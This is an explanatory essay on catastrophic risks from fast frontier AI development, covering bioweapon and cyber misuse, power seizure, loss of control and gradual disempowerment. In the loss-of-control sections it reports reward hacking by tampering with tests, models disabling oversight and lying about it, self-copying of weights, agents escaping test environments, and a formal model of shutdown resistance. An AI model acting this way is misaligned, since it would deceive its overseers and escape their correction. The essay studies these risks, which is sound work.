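# Catastrophic risks from fast commercial AI development, and why companies may underestimate them

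## What counts as a catastrophe, and how AI systems reach the public

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause harm that threatens whole societies or all of humanity. The concern here is with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available, which a handful of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train and sell. People could use such a model as a weapon, or the model could act against its builders' intentions. Harm could also build up slowly as institutions hand their work over to machines. Some researchers, including some at these companies, argue that fast commercial development increases these risks and that developers misjudge the models they release. Many others disagree with them about the danger or the remedy.

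A catastrophe is harm that kills or disempowers people on a very large scale, from millions of deaths upward. An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity can't recover, because it has gone extinct or permanently lost the ability to shape its future. The survivors of a plague that killed a third of humanity could rebuild, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove would be existential even if it killed few people. Writers use different thresholds for catastrophe. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) set theirs at harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people today. An attack that killed five million people in one country could fall short of that threshold, though few would hesitate to call it a catastrophe.

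The argument about AI companies contains three claims that people often conflate: that AI could cause a catastrophe, that fast development makes one more likely, and that developers underestimate the danger. Each needs its own evidence. Someone could accept that AI might kill millions but deny that speed raises the risk, arguing that fast development also brings defences sooner. Someone else might think that developers recognise the danger but continue because each fears its competitors.

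The claim about speed is the hardest of them to pin down. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that the rate of progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Taken strictly, this is a claim about when the risks arrive. It implies that the total risk grows only if safety research, law and outside scrutiny fail to speed up at the same rate. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) supports that premise with an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety. But a count of papers is a rough measure of effort, and effort can shift. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 77% rise in the working weeks its researchers devoted to safety and alignment (making systems pursue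 what people intend) between January and September 2026. Growth picked up markedly after a security incident in July, which is some evidence that safety work increases more in response to problems than in anticipation of them.

### From training to release

Developers build a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, a large network of numbers learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing and code. After each poor guess, the training process adjusts the numbers slightly in a way that would have improved the guess. Developers can track this stage by perplexity, which measures how badly the network predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A network that gave every correct fragment a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of ten. Dangerous knowledge can first appear at this stage, because a model that predicts texts on virology or software flaws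 well has learned a good deal about those subjects. Nobody programs these abilities in or has a full list of them when pretraining ends.

Next comes reinforcement learning, training by trial and error in which the model attempts set tasks and is rewarded for success. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi interprets OpenAI's own perplexity figures as showing that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all the company's progress in that time therefore came from the stages after pretraining. Pretraining has since started to improve again. Reinforcement learning can give a model the wrong goal. Bengio and colleagues explain that the reward rarely captures everything the developer wanted, so a system can end up pursuing the letter of the task. For example, a coding model might earn its reward by tampering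 with the tests, which is a form of what researchers call reward hacking. This is a nuisance in a coding model, but the same habit could be far worse in a system that controls something important.

Then the developer runs pre-release evaluations, which test what the model can do and what it tends to do. These can show that a dangerous ability exists but can't reliably rule one out, because a model that fails a task in one setting may manage it in a slightly different one. Evaluations can also be hazardous themselves. Testers often run the model as an agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, and an agent can reach beyond the test. Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during testing that the company disclosed in July 2026.

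A developer's staff may use a model before any customer does, which is called internal deployment. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models, with training runs that ended between July and October 2026, that were already speeding up the company's research. Two risks can begin at this stage. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. The other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Neither requires a product launch, so the public release date is a poor guide to when the risk starts.

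Public release gives strangers access to the model, which leads to misuse on a large scale. Developers add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filters, and limits on who gets access. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model. Gradual harm also begins after release, once firms and governments come to rely on the system and feel pressure to drop costly human checks on its decisions.

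Developers continue to extend AI systems after release. GPT-4 produced text and took no actions by itself, but Bengio and colleagues note that engineers quickly adapted it to browse the web, design and run chemistry experiments, and operate other software, including other AI models. Each addition can let the system act on knowledge that was harmless in a chat window, so an evaluation done before release may no longer describe the system people are using.

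### Three ways to miss a harm

Suppose a planned release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. The developer may leave this risk out of its assessment because it never thought of how that catastrophe could happen. It may consider the risk but estimate it at one in a million. Or it may estimate the risk correctly and release the model anyway, because nearly everyone who would die is outside the company. Economists call harm that falls on people other than the decision-makers an externality.

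Ignorance is the easiest of these to document. New abilities often come to light only after deployment, for example when people add tools to a model, as they did with GPT-4. Underrating is much harder to prove, since it requires a known risk and a correct estimate to compare with the developer's. The closest thing to a test so far comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both organizations knew of the risk, and METR had seen extensive internal data. They still seem to have disagreed about where the models stood relative to that threshold, though this falls well short of proof that a developer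 underrated a catastrophic risk.

When the harm is an externality, a company can judge the risk correctly and still accept it, because the harm falls on others. Bengio and colleagues warn of companies, militaries and governments that reap the rewards of AI and leave society to deal with the consequences. Grey and Segerie list corporate indifference, the acceptance of known risks for profit, among the things that make every other AI risk worse. Better tests help a company that doesn't know the risks, and outside review helps one that is overconfident, but a company that knowingly accepts the risks will change course only if somebody changes what it stands to lose.

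### How fast the models improve

The most widely cited measure of pace is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a set, most of it software work, and then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks. It fits a logistic curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b · log t)))

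Here t is the time a task takes a person, p is the agent's chance of success, and a and b are the two numbers chosen to fit the curve. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p is one half, which gives log t = a/b. A horizon of one hour means the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, however long the agent itself runs.

In January 2026 METR (2026) published estimates that included these:

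| Model | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 |

The horizon doubled every 196 days measured from 2019, every 131 days measured from 2023, and every 89 days measured from 2024. METR (2026) then described a correction in March that lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that the update found models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon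 grows tenfold in a year.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR's January set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

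A subtler problem is that multiplying a time horizon by the same factor does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how difficulty for AI changes with the time a task takes humans, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By METR's figures, models crossed most of that easy range between GPT-4o, at about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60. Some of the very fast doubling since 2024 may therefore be an artifact of the measure.

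The larger doubt is about what kind of work the tasks represent. Reinforcement learning has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and benchmarks favour such tasks for the same reason. METR's November update added tasks that require judgement, and the models did poorly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work. OpenAI's own figures give him considerable support. Its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, but the benchmark suggests they should succeed half the time on tasks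 that take a week. The shorter horizon is probably the better guide for forecasts of automated research, though the benchmark may be more accurate for attacks on computer systems, where the attacker knows at once whether the attack worked.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar puzzle environments to test how efficiently a system learns new skills, rose even faster. When the test was released in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a special harness. The 62.7% is the score to compare with March's, and the gap between the two September scores shows how much the software around a model can add to its performance.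 The foundation denies that a top score proves human-level general intelligence, because the puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the world. OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

The most important question is whether AI now speeds up its own development, and some of the best evidence is hidden. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. They found that the company's models had improved on a benchmark index at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it is very uncertain about that share and warns that the index favours easily checked tasks. In informal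 polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at around twelvefold, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, so outsiders can't yet check METR's judgement that the pace has roughly doubled.

### An old warning with a shorter clock

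Warnings about intelligent machines predate the AI industry. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from people, and within a decade another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them. Both argued from principle, long before there were such machines to study. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues, including some of the field's founders, wrote in *Science* that companies might build systems that outperform people across many critical domains within that decade or the next, and that unchecked progress could end in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

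In the autumn of 2026, some prominent figures in AI warned that a catastrophe could be only months away. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, and he called for slower development. In November Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which collected his remark and several like it, calls such a short timeline an outlier even among people who fear extinction, most of whom expect such extreme risks in a few years, if at all. It also names METR's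 redacted study as the most influential new evidence behind the alarm.

Views on these risks fall into four groups. Some people expect a sudden catastrophe: a system far more capable than people escapes control, or arms an attacker, before anyone can respond. Others expect gradual harm, as people hand over work and decisions one sensible step at a time until they can no longer take them back. Many AI developers want to move quickly because they think the benefits are enormous and that developers learn to make AI safe by putting it to use. Sceptics regard AI as an ordinary technology that will spread slowly and leave time for the usual remedies.

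## The case that fast AI development could cause sudden catastrophe

Societies usually learn to handle a dangerous technology by trial and error. Early aircraft crashed, investigators worked out why, and later aircraft were safer. People who fear a sudden AI catastrophe think this method could fail, because the first major accident might kill so many people, or leave an AI system so firmly in charge, that nobody could apply the lesson. They think fast development makes this more likely, because companies keep building more capable models before researchers have understood the previous ones.

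In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues argue that AI progress need not stop at human ability. AI systems already outdo people at strategy games and at predicting how proteins fold. They also work faster than people and can run in millions of copies, so a system that only matched a good expert could do the work of a huge number of experts. Bengio and colleagues conclude that preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too early. If they are right, someone can think a catastrophe unlikely and still want strong precautions. The conclusion is weaker for precautions that have dangers of their own. Keeping the best AI in a few trusted hands, for example, would make tyranny easier.

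### Where the danger comes from

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, name four sources of danger:

- Malicious use is deliberate harm by terrorists, governments or anyone else with access to a powerful model.
- An AI race is competition that pushes companies and countries to deploy systems before they are safe.
- Organisational failure covers accidents, leaks, thefts and suppressed warnings inside the institutions that build AI, much like the failures behind Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.
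- Rogue AI is a system that pursues goals its builders never intended and slips out of their control.

These sources of risk can combine. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine a start-up that shares a model for designing medicines with approved researchers. Within weeks the model leaks, and an extremist group uses it to engineer a virus after years of failed attempts. The group already intended harm, but it needed the leaked model to succeed.

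Grey and Segerie instead count competition and accidents, like corporate indifference, as amplifiers of other risks. That description seems better for competition, because a race to release models would kill people only if someone misused the models or the models went wrong.

Having more developers also makes it more likely that one of them will misjudge a model's safety. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that when several groups could release a dangerous model, the least cautious group decides for everyone. Suppose twenty groups have such a model, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish the weights. The chance that at least one of them publishes is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The other groups' caution doesn't help, since nobody can recall published weights.

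### An engineered pandemic

Someone who wanted to cause a pandemic would have to learn how to make a suitable pathogen, obtain the materials, do the laboratory work, and release the pathogen so that it spread faster than the response. Some people certainly have the motive. In 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, hoping to bring about the end of the world, and killed 13 people. A virus could have brought them much closer to that goal. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected one in four Americans and half of all Europeans within 100 days of its detection.

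One protection against engineered pandemics is that few people have both the wish and the skill to cause one. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people are able to create new pathogens, and they argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number. If they are right, and AI raised the number to three million, the risk would rise a hundredfold. But the proportionality is a guess. The risk could rise by more, because people who learned the skill at a university spent years among colleagues who might have noticed something wrong, and people taught only by a chatbot did not. But those people would probably be worse at everything a chatbot can't teach, which could keep the increase smaller.

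Frontier models clearly have book knowledge of biology. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, finds that they now score far higher on its biology questions than people with doctorates or similar experience, who score 38%. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts of the evidence up to December 2025, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols.

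Specialised AI tools can also design proteins and even whole genomes. Researchers have used one to generate a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria rather than people. A survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. However, the tools' designs often fail, so a terrorist who relied on them would need more laboratory skill to find one that worked.

The laboratory work is the step most in doubt. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do it. Their randomised trial had 153 participants with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who spent up to eight weeks on tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind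 and OpenAI, without the usual filters on dangerous requests. Everyone took safety training and a four-hour course in using AI, but was taught no biology. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The table compares the results with what people had expected.

| | With AI | Internet only |
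|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption for the core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actually completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI group did no better on the core tasks, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they afterwards pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. AI probably helped a little, but a tenfold effect on tasks like these looks very unlikely.

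The models available to these novices included o3, which had done well against the specialists. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not know enough to spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Some laboratory knowledge is probably easier to show than to describe.

Other results are more worrying. AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. This is consistent with the trial if AI makes planning much easier but helps much less with carrying out the plan.

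Developers treat some of the models used in the trial as potentially dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in 2025, although its tests had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's threshold for weapons-related abilities. Bengio and colleagues explain in the international report that Anthropic did this because it could not rule out that further testing would find such evidence. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5, which participants could use in the trial's last two weeks.

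The trial's result doesn't conflict with Anthropic's cautious threshold. Anthropic added safeguards because it couldn't show they were unnecessary, and the trial couldn't have shown that either, since it couldn't rule out a 2.6-fold effect. The trial also measured ordinary beginners, whereas the greater danger may come from a patient person with some training in biology. Experts still disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have some skill. Models have improved since the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial is still good evidence against the idea that the chatbots of mid-2025 enabled anyone to make a plague at home, especially since participants didn't have to find materials or set up a laboratory.

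### Attacks on critical infrastructure

A cyberattack could kill on a catastrophic scale if it cut off power, water or communications over a large area long enough for hospitals and food supplies to fail. The attacker would have to find a weakness, get into a network, move through it to the computers that control physical equipment, and keep the damage going while operators tried to repair it.

AI has made the most obvious progress on the early steps. In a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the weaknesses that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues, who cite both cases in the international report, also note that AI systems at the time couldn't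 reliably carry out long attacks by themselves, because they lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

That weakness has shrunk. AISI built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture completely, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

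By May the best result was 6 successes in 10 attempts, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 proves little by itself, because chance alone would produce an improvement at least that large about 18% of the time if nothing had changed between the two sets of attempts. The more important result in May was that a model completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that attack before. An attacker who wanted to shut down a power station would have to reach systems of that kind.

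The longer-term trend supports this. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, though AISI couldn't yet tell whether a new, faster trend had begun.

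The simulated networks had no active defenders, however, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them, but that the tests don't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

The most doubtful step is the one from breaking into a network to causing deaths on a huge scale. An electricity company under attack has engineers who can disconnect machines and restore systems. To kill millions, an attacker would have to overwhelm many such companies at once and keep doing so for weeks. The best reply is that automation could make that many attacks possible. The supply of skilled people limits how many attacks a criminal group or a government can run today, and fully automated attacks would remove that limit.

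Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first. But attackers can tolerate many failures, while a hospital or power company needs tools it knows are reliable, and there is no standard way to check the quality of AI tools. Defenders may also run short of time, because once an open-weight model matches a frontier model, anyone can use the same abilities without safeguards. In 2025 open-weight models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months, and by July 2026 AISI found that the gap had narrowed. AISI warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

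### Seizure of power by a small group

A dictator needs soldiers, officials and informers, and a regime can fall when enough of them refuse to obey. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could do much of these people's work, so that an ever smaller group could watch and control a whole population. Dictatorships have often been vulnerable when the dictator died, but AI could also make such a regime last by keeping the government running without a break. If nobody could ever reverse the takeover, it would be an existential catastrophe.

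The group would first need control of AI well ahead of what others had. It would then have to get that AI into the army, the police or the administration, turn it against the lawful government, and keep power while everyone else tried to resist. Fast development could help the group get far enough ahead. At the pace METR reported in November, a six-month lead means a large difference in ability, though it might hardly matter in a slower-moving technology.

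A conspiracy might also begin inside a developer. In the international report, Bengio and colleagues describe tampering, in which someone interferes with the development of an AI system to change how it later behaves. If ministries, banks and armies all relied on one company's model, a few insiders who had secretly trained it to favour them could gain influence over all those institutions at once. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives. Nobody has established that tampering would work in practice, and some researchers think security measures will be enough to prevent it.

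The first step, gaining a decisive lead, is the most doubtful. Several developers have models of roughly similar strength, and a government that saw one pulling far ahead could intervene while it still controlled the army. Secrecy would weaken that protection, because companies use their strongest models internally before the public knows about them. But a group that kept its lead secret would have trouble getting its AI into the army and the police, since it would have to show them what the system could do.

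Better alignment does little against this danger, because a usurper would want a perfectly obedient AI. Restricting powerful models to a few trusted people, as a precaution against pandemics and cyberattacks, makes terrorism harder but also makes a coup easier. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for a democratically accountable body that would control any extremely dangerous systems, under strong checks and balances. That would be a good outcome, but the proposal leaves open how to achieve it while private companies own the systems.

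### Loss of control

The last of the four harms can happen without anyone intending it. The argument for it has four premises: training rewards a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what developers want; capable systems pursue the proxy in ways nobody foresaw; keeping resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal; and people can't correct a system that can outwit them. In the international report, Bengio and colleagues add that someone must also deploy the system where it has, or can gain, the access it needs to do harm, such as control of cloud computers or permission to move money.

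**Training rewards a proxy for what developers want.** In one experiment, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but didn't make its answers more accurate. A model can also learn the wrong behavior from a sensible reward. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

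A sceptic can answer that a modern language model has little in common with that agent. It has learned from an enormous amount of writing about what people want, and it usually interprets vague requests sensibly. When it doesn't, customers complain and the developer improves the training. This is a good objection, and these points explain much of why chatbots are useful. But a model may predict what people want without being disposed to do it, and developers can correct only the faults that somebody notices. The experiment with human evaluators is troubling because the training rewarded answers whose faults the evaluators had missed.

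**A more capable system can find more ways to pursue the proxy it is rewarded for**, including some that its developers would have forbidden if they had thought of them. The international report cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in the feedback they receive.

This may show only that clever systems are good at cheating in exercises. A coding model that tampers with a test earns a reward in that exercise and may have no aim that lasts beyond it. Developers can also penalise cheating when they find it. Defenders of the premise reply that a system needs no inner desires, only a persistent tendency to bring about some result, and that companies are training agents to have that tendency because customers will pay for it. New tests and training methods have reduced evasive behaviour without eliminating it, and some penalties have taught models to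 hide the behaviour from the people monitoring them.

**Keeping resources and avoiding shutdown help an agent reach most goals.** An agent whose goal is to run a delivery network for ten years will fail if someone switches it off, and it will probably do better with more money and computers. The same is true of an agent whose goal is to cure a disease. A drive for self-preservation could therefore arise as a by-product of other goals, without anyone programming it. In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues write that such a system could win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers, form alliances with people and other AI systems, and copy itself across the world's servers as computer worms do.

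A simple model shows why such a system might behave well for years. Suppose it values completing its goal at V, counts a failed attempt to resist shutdown as a loss of C, and expects resistance to succeed with probability p. If compliance is worth nothing to it either way, it gains by resisting only when

pV > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (V + C).

If a failed attempt is ten times as bad as success is good, the system will comply until its chance of success passes 10/11, or about 91%. People could learn little about its goals from its obedience up to that point, since a system with harmless goals would have obeyed too.

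This premise is the most doubtful of the four. The model assumes a goal that extends far beyond the current task, but an agent that aims only to finish a spreadsheet today has little use for a data centre. Developers might also train a system to value correction, which would make accepting shutdown part of its goal. The laboratory evidence is suggestive but limited. Models have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, but only after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs". In another experiment, researchers presented files to a model as its own weights, and the model copied them to a new server when it had the opportunity.

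Developers may not be able to train the problem away easily. They have strong reasons to build agents with longer-term goals, because a customer who wants a whole project done gains less from an agent that stops after each small task. They would also have to instill a willingness to accept correction through the same imperfect training that shapes the rest of the agent's behavior, so a developer who wanted an agent that always accepts shutdown might get one that accepts it only while someone is watching. However, nobody has yet shown that training will produce agents with lasting goals of their own.

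If an AI system could predict how people would check on it, hide what it was doing and copy itself elsewhere before they reacted, they would have no dependable way to stop it, and it would be too late to retrain it.

But overseers have advantages other than intelligence. A prison guard can hold a much cleverer prisoner because the guard has the keys. People control AI systems' electricity, computers and permissions, and can use other AI systems to watch for trouble. To escape these controls, a system would need to combine several advanced abilities and use them reliably over a long period. On the evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems were not close to doing this. Agents failed at long tasks and couldn't reliably get through the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. METR's newer measurements show that agents have since improved at long tasks,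 and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into another company's computer systems.

Bengio and colleagues point out in *Science* that using AI to guard AI is also circular, because people must learn how to make AI systems safe before they can trust powerful ones as guards. The prison comparison has its own weakness, because companies have commercial reasons to give AI systems more freedom. An agent that can spend money, run code and contact people is worth far more than one that has to ask first, and companies that grant those permissions will put pressure on competitors that don't.

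Analysts who spoke to ABC News in September 2026 disagreed sharply about the scenario. Peter Slattery, a researcher at MIT, took it seriously but said it was very uncertain whether AI could repeatedly improve itself. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, thought existential risk got more attention than its likelihood warranted (ABC News, *What are the top threats posed by AI*, 2026). Some of the sceptics complained that such warnings are usually vague hypotheticals.

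Critics who call the case vague have a point. Experts don't agree on which abilities would make a system impossible to correct, or how strong those abilities would have to be, and the international report lists the lack of detailed threat models among the main gaps in the evidence. This vagueness seriously weakens any prediction that disaster will come by a particular date. It weakens the case for caution less, because a developer that can't identify the dangerous abilities also can't tell how far its next model is from having them.

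## The case that harm could build up gradually

Some researchers fear a catastrophe that builds up gradually, without an attack, a coup or an escaped AI system for people to react to. Companies and governments could adopt AI systems one at a time, each for a good reason, until people no longer had any real influence over the economy or the state. If every system worked as intended, nobody could trace the harm to a faulty release.

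If this is right, a developer could correctly conclude that releasing its model adds almost nothing to the danger and still help cause a disaster, because thousands of other companies could release models after correctly reaching the same conclusion.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the chance of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that wear down society's ability to recover, until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

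Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, convincing fakes have made it hard to know what to believe, governments watch everyone, and criminals can break in through household devices. People usually treat harms like these as ethical or social problems, separate from extinction. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. A society with fewer of these problems might have survived the attack, but in this one unstable markets crash, riots follow, distrust hampers every attempt to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

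Suppose that society recovers from any shock smaller than R, and that shocks of size R or larger arrive at a rate of k/R per century, where k is a constant. If the build-up of harm halves R, the rate of collapse doubles, even though the shocks are no worse than before.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but not much reason to expect it to be permanent, since economies recovered from COVID-19. Her scenario therefore makes a better case for catastrophe than for existential catastrophe.

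*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any collapse, while all three may seem to be working better than ever. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists this separately from Kasirzadeh's risk because the two rest on different assumptions. A decade without blackouts or market crashes would be reassuring about Kasirzadeh's scenario, but gradual disempowerment could still be happening.

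### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people both because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and payment for labour has made up around 60% for over a century. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people earn that money by doing work that companies need. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them a reason to educate their citizens and grant them rights. Cultures also depend on people, since an ideology that ruins everyone who believes it tends to die out.

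States funded by oil revenue give some idea of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as examples of governments that can ignore most citizens because they don't rely on their taxes and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

AI could reduce dependence on people in one sector after another, even if everyone involved makes sensible choices. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments may decide faster and better than a competitor that waits for human approval. It also avoids the payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules that come with human staff. Students and employers then have less reason to invest in skills that machines may soon have, so human workers become less skilled before machines are ready to replace them. Governments face similar pressure from rival states.

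People would find this shift hard to reverse. A strike achieves little if the employer doesn't need the strikers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies loses less when its citizens are unhappy, and automated police don't refuse orders. The companies that gain most can use their new wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone a comfortable income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would need the government to provide the support that the economy no longer did, and it might not.

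"Gradual Disempowerment" describes two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose any real influence, while economic activity increasingly serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Even the first outcome would be an existential catastrophe if permanent, but someone who worries mainly about mass death could accept the argument for it without being very alarmed.

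### The production web

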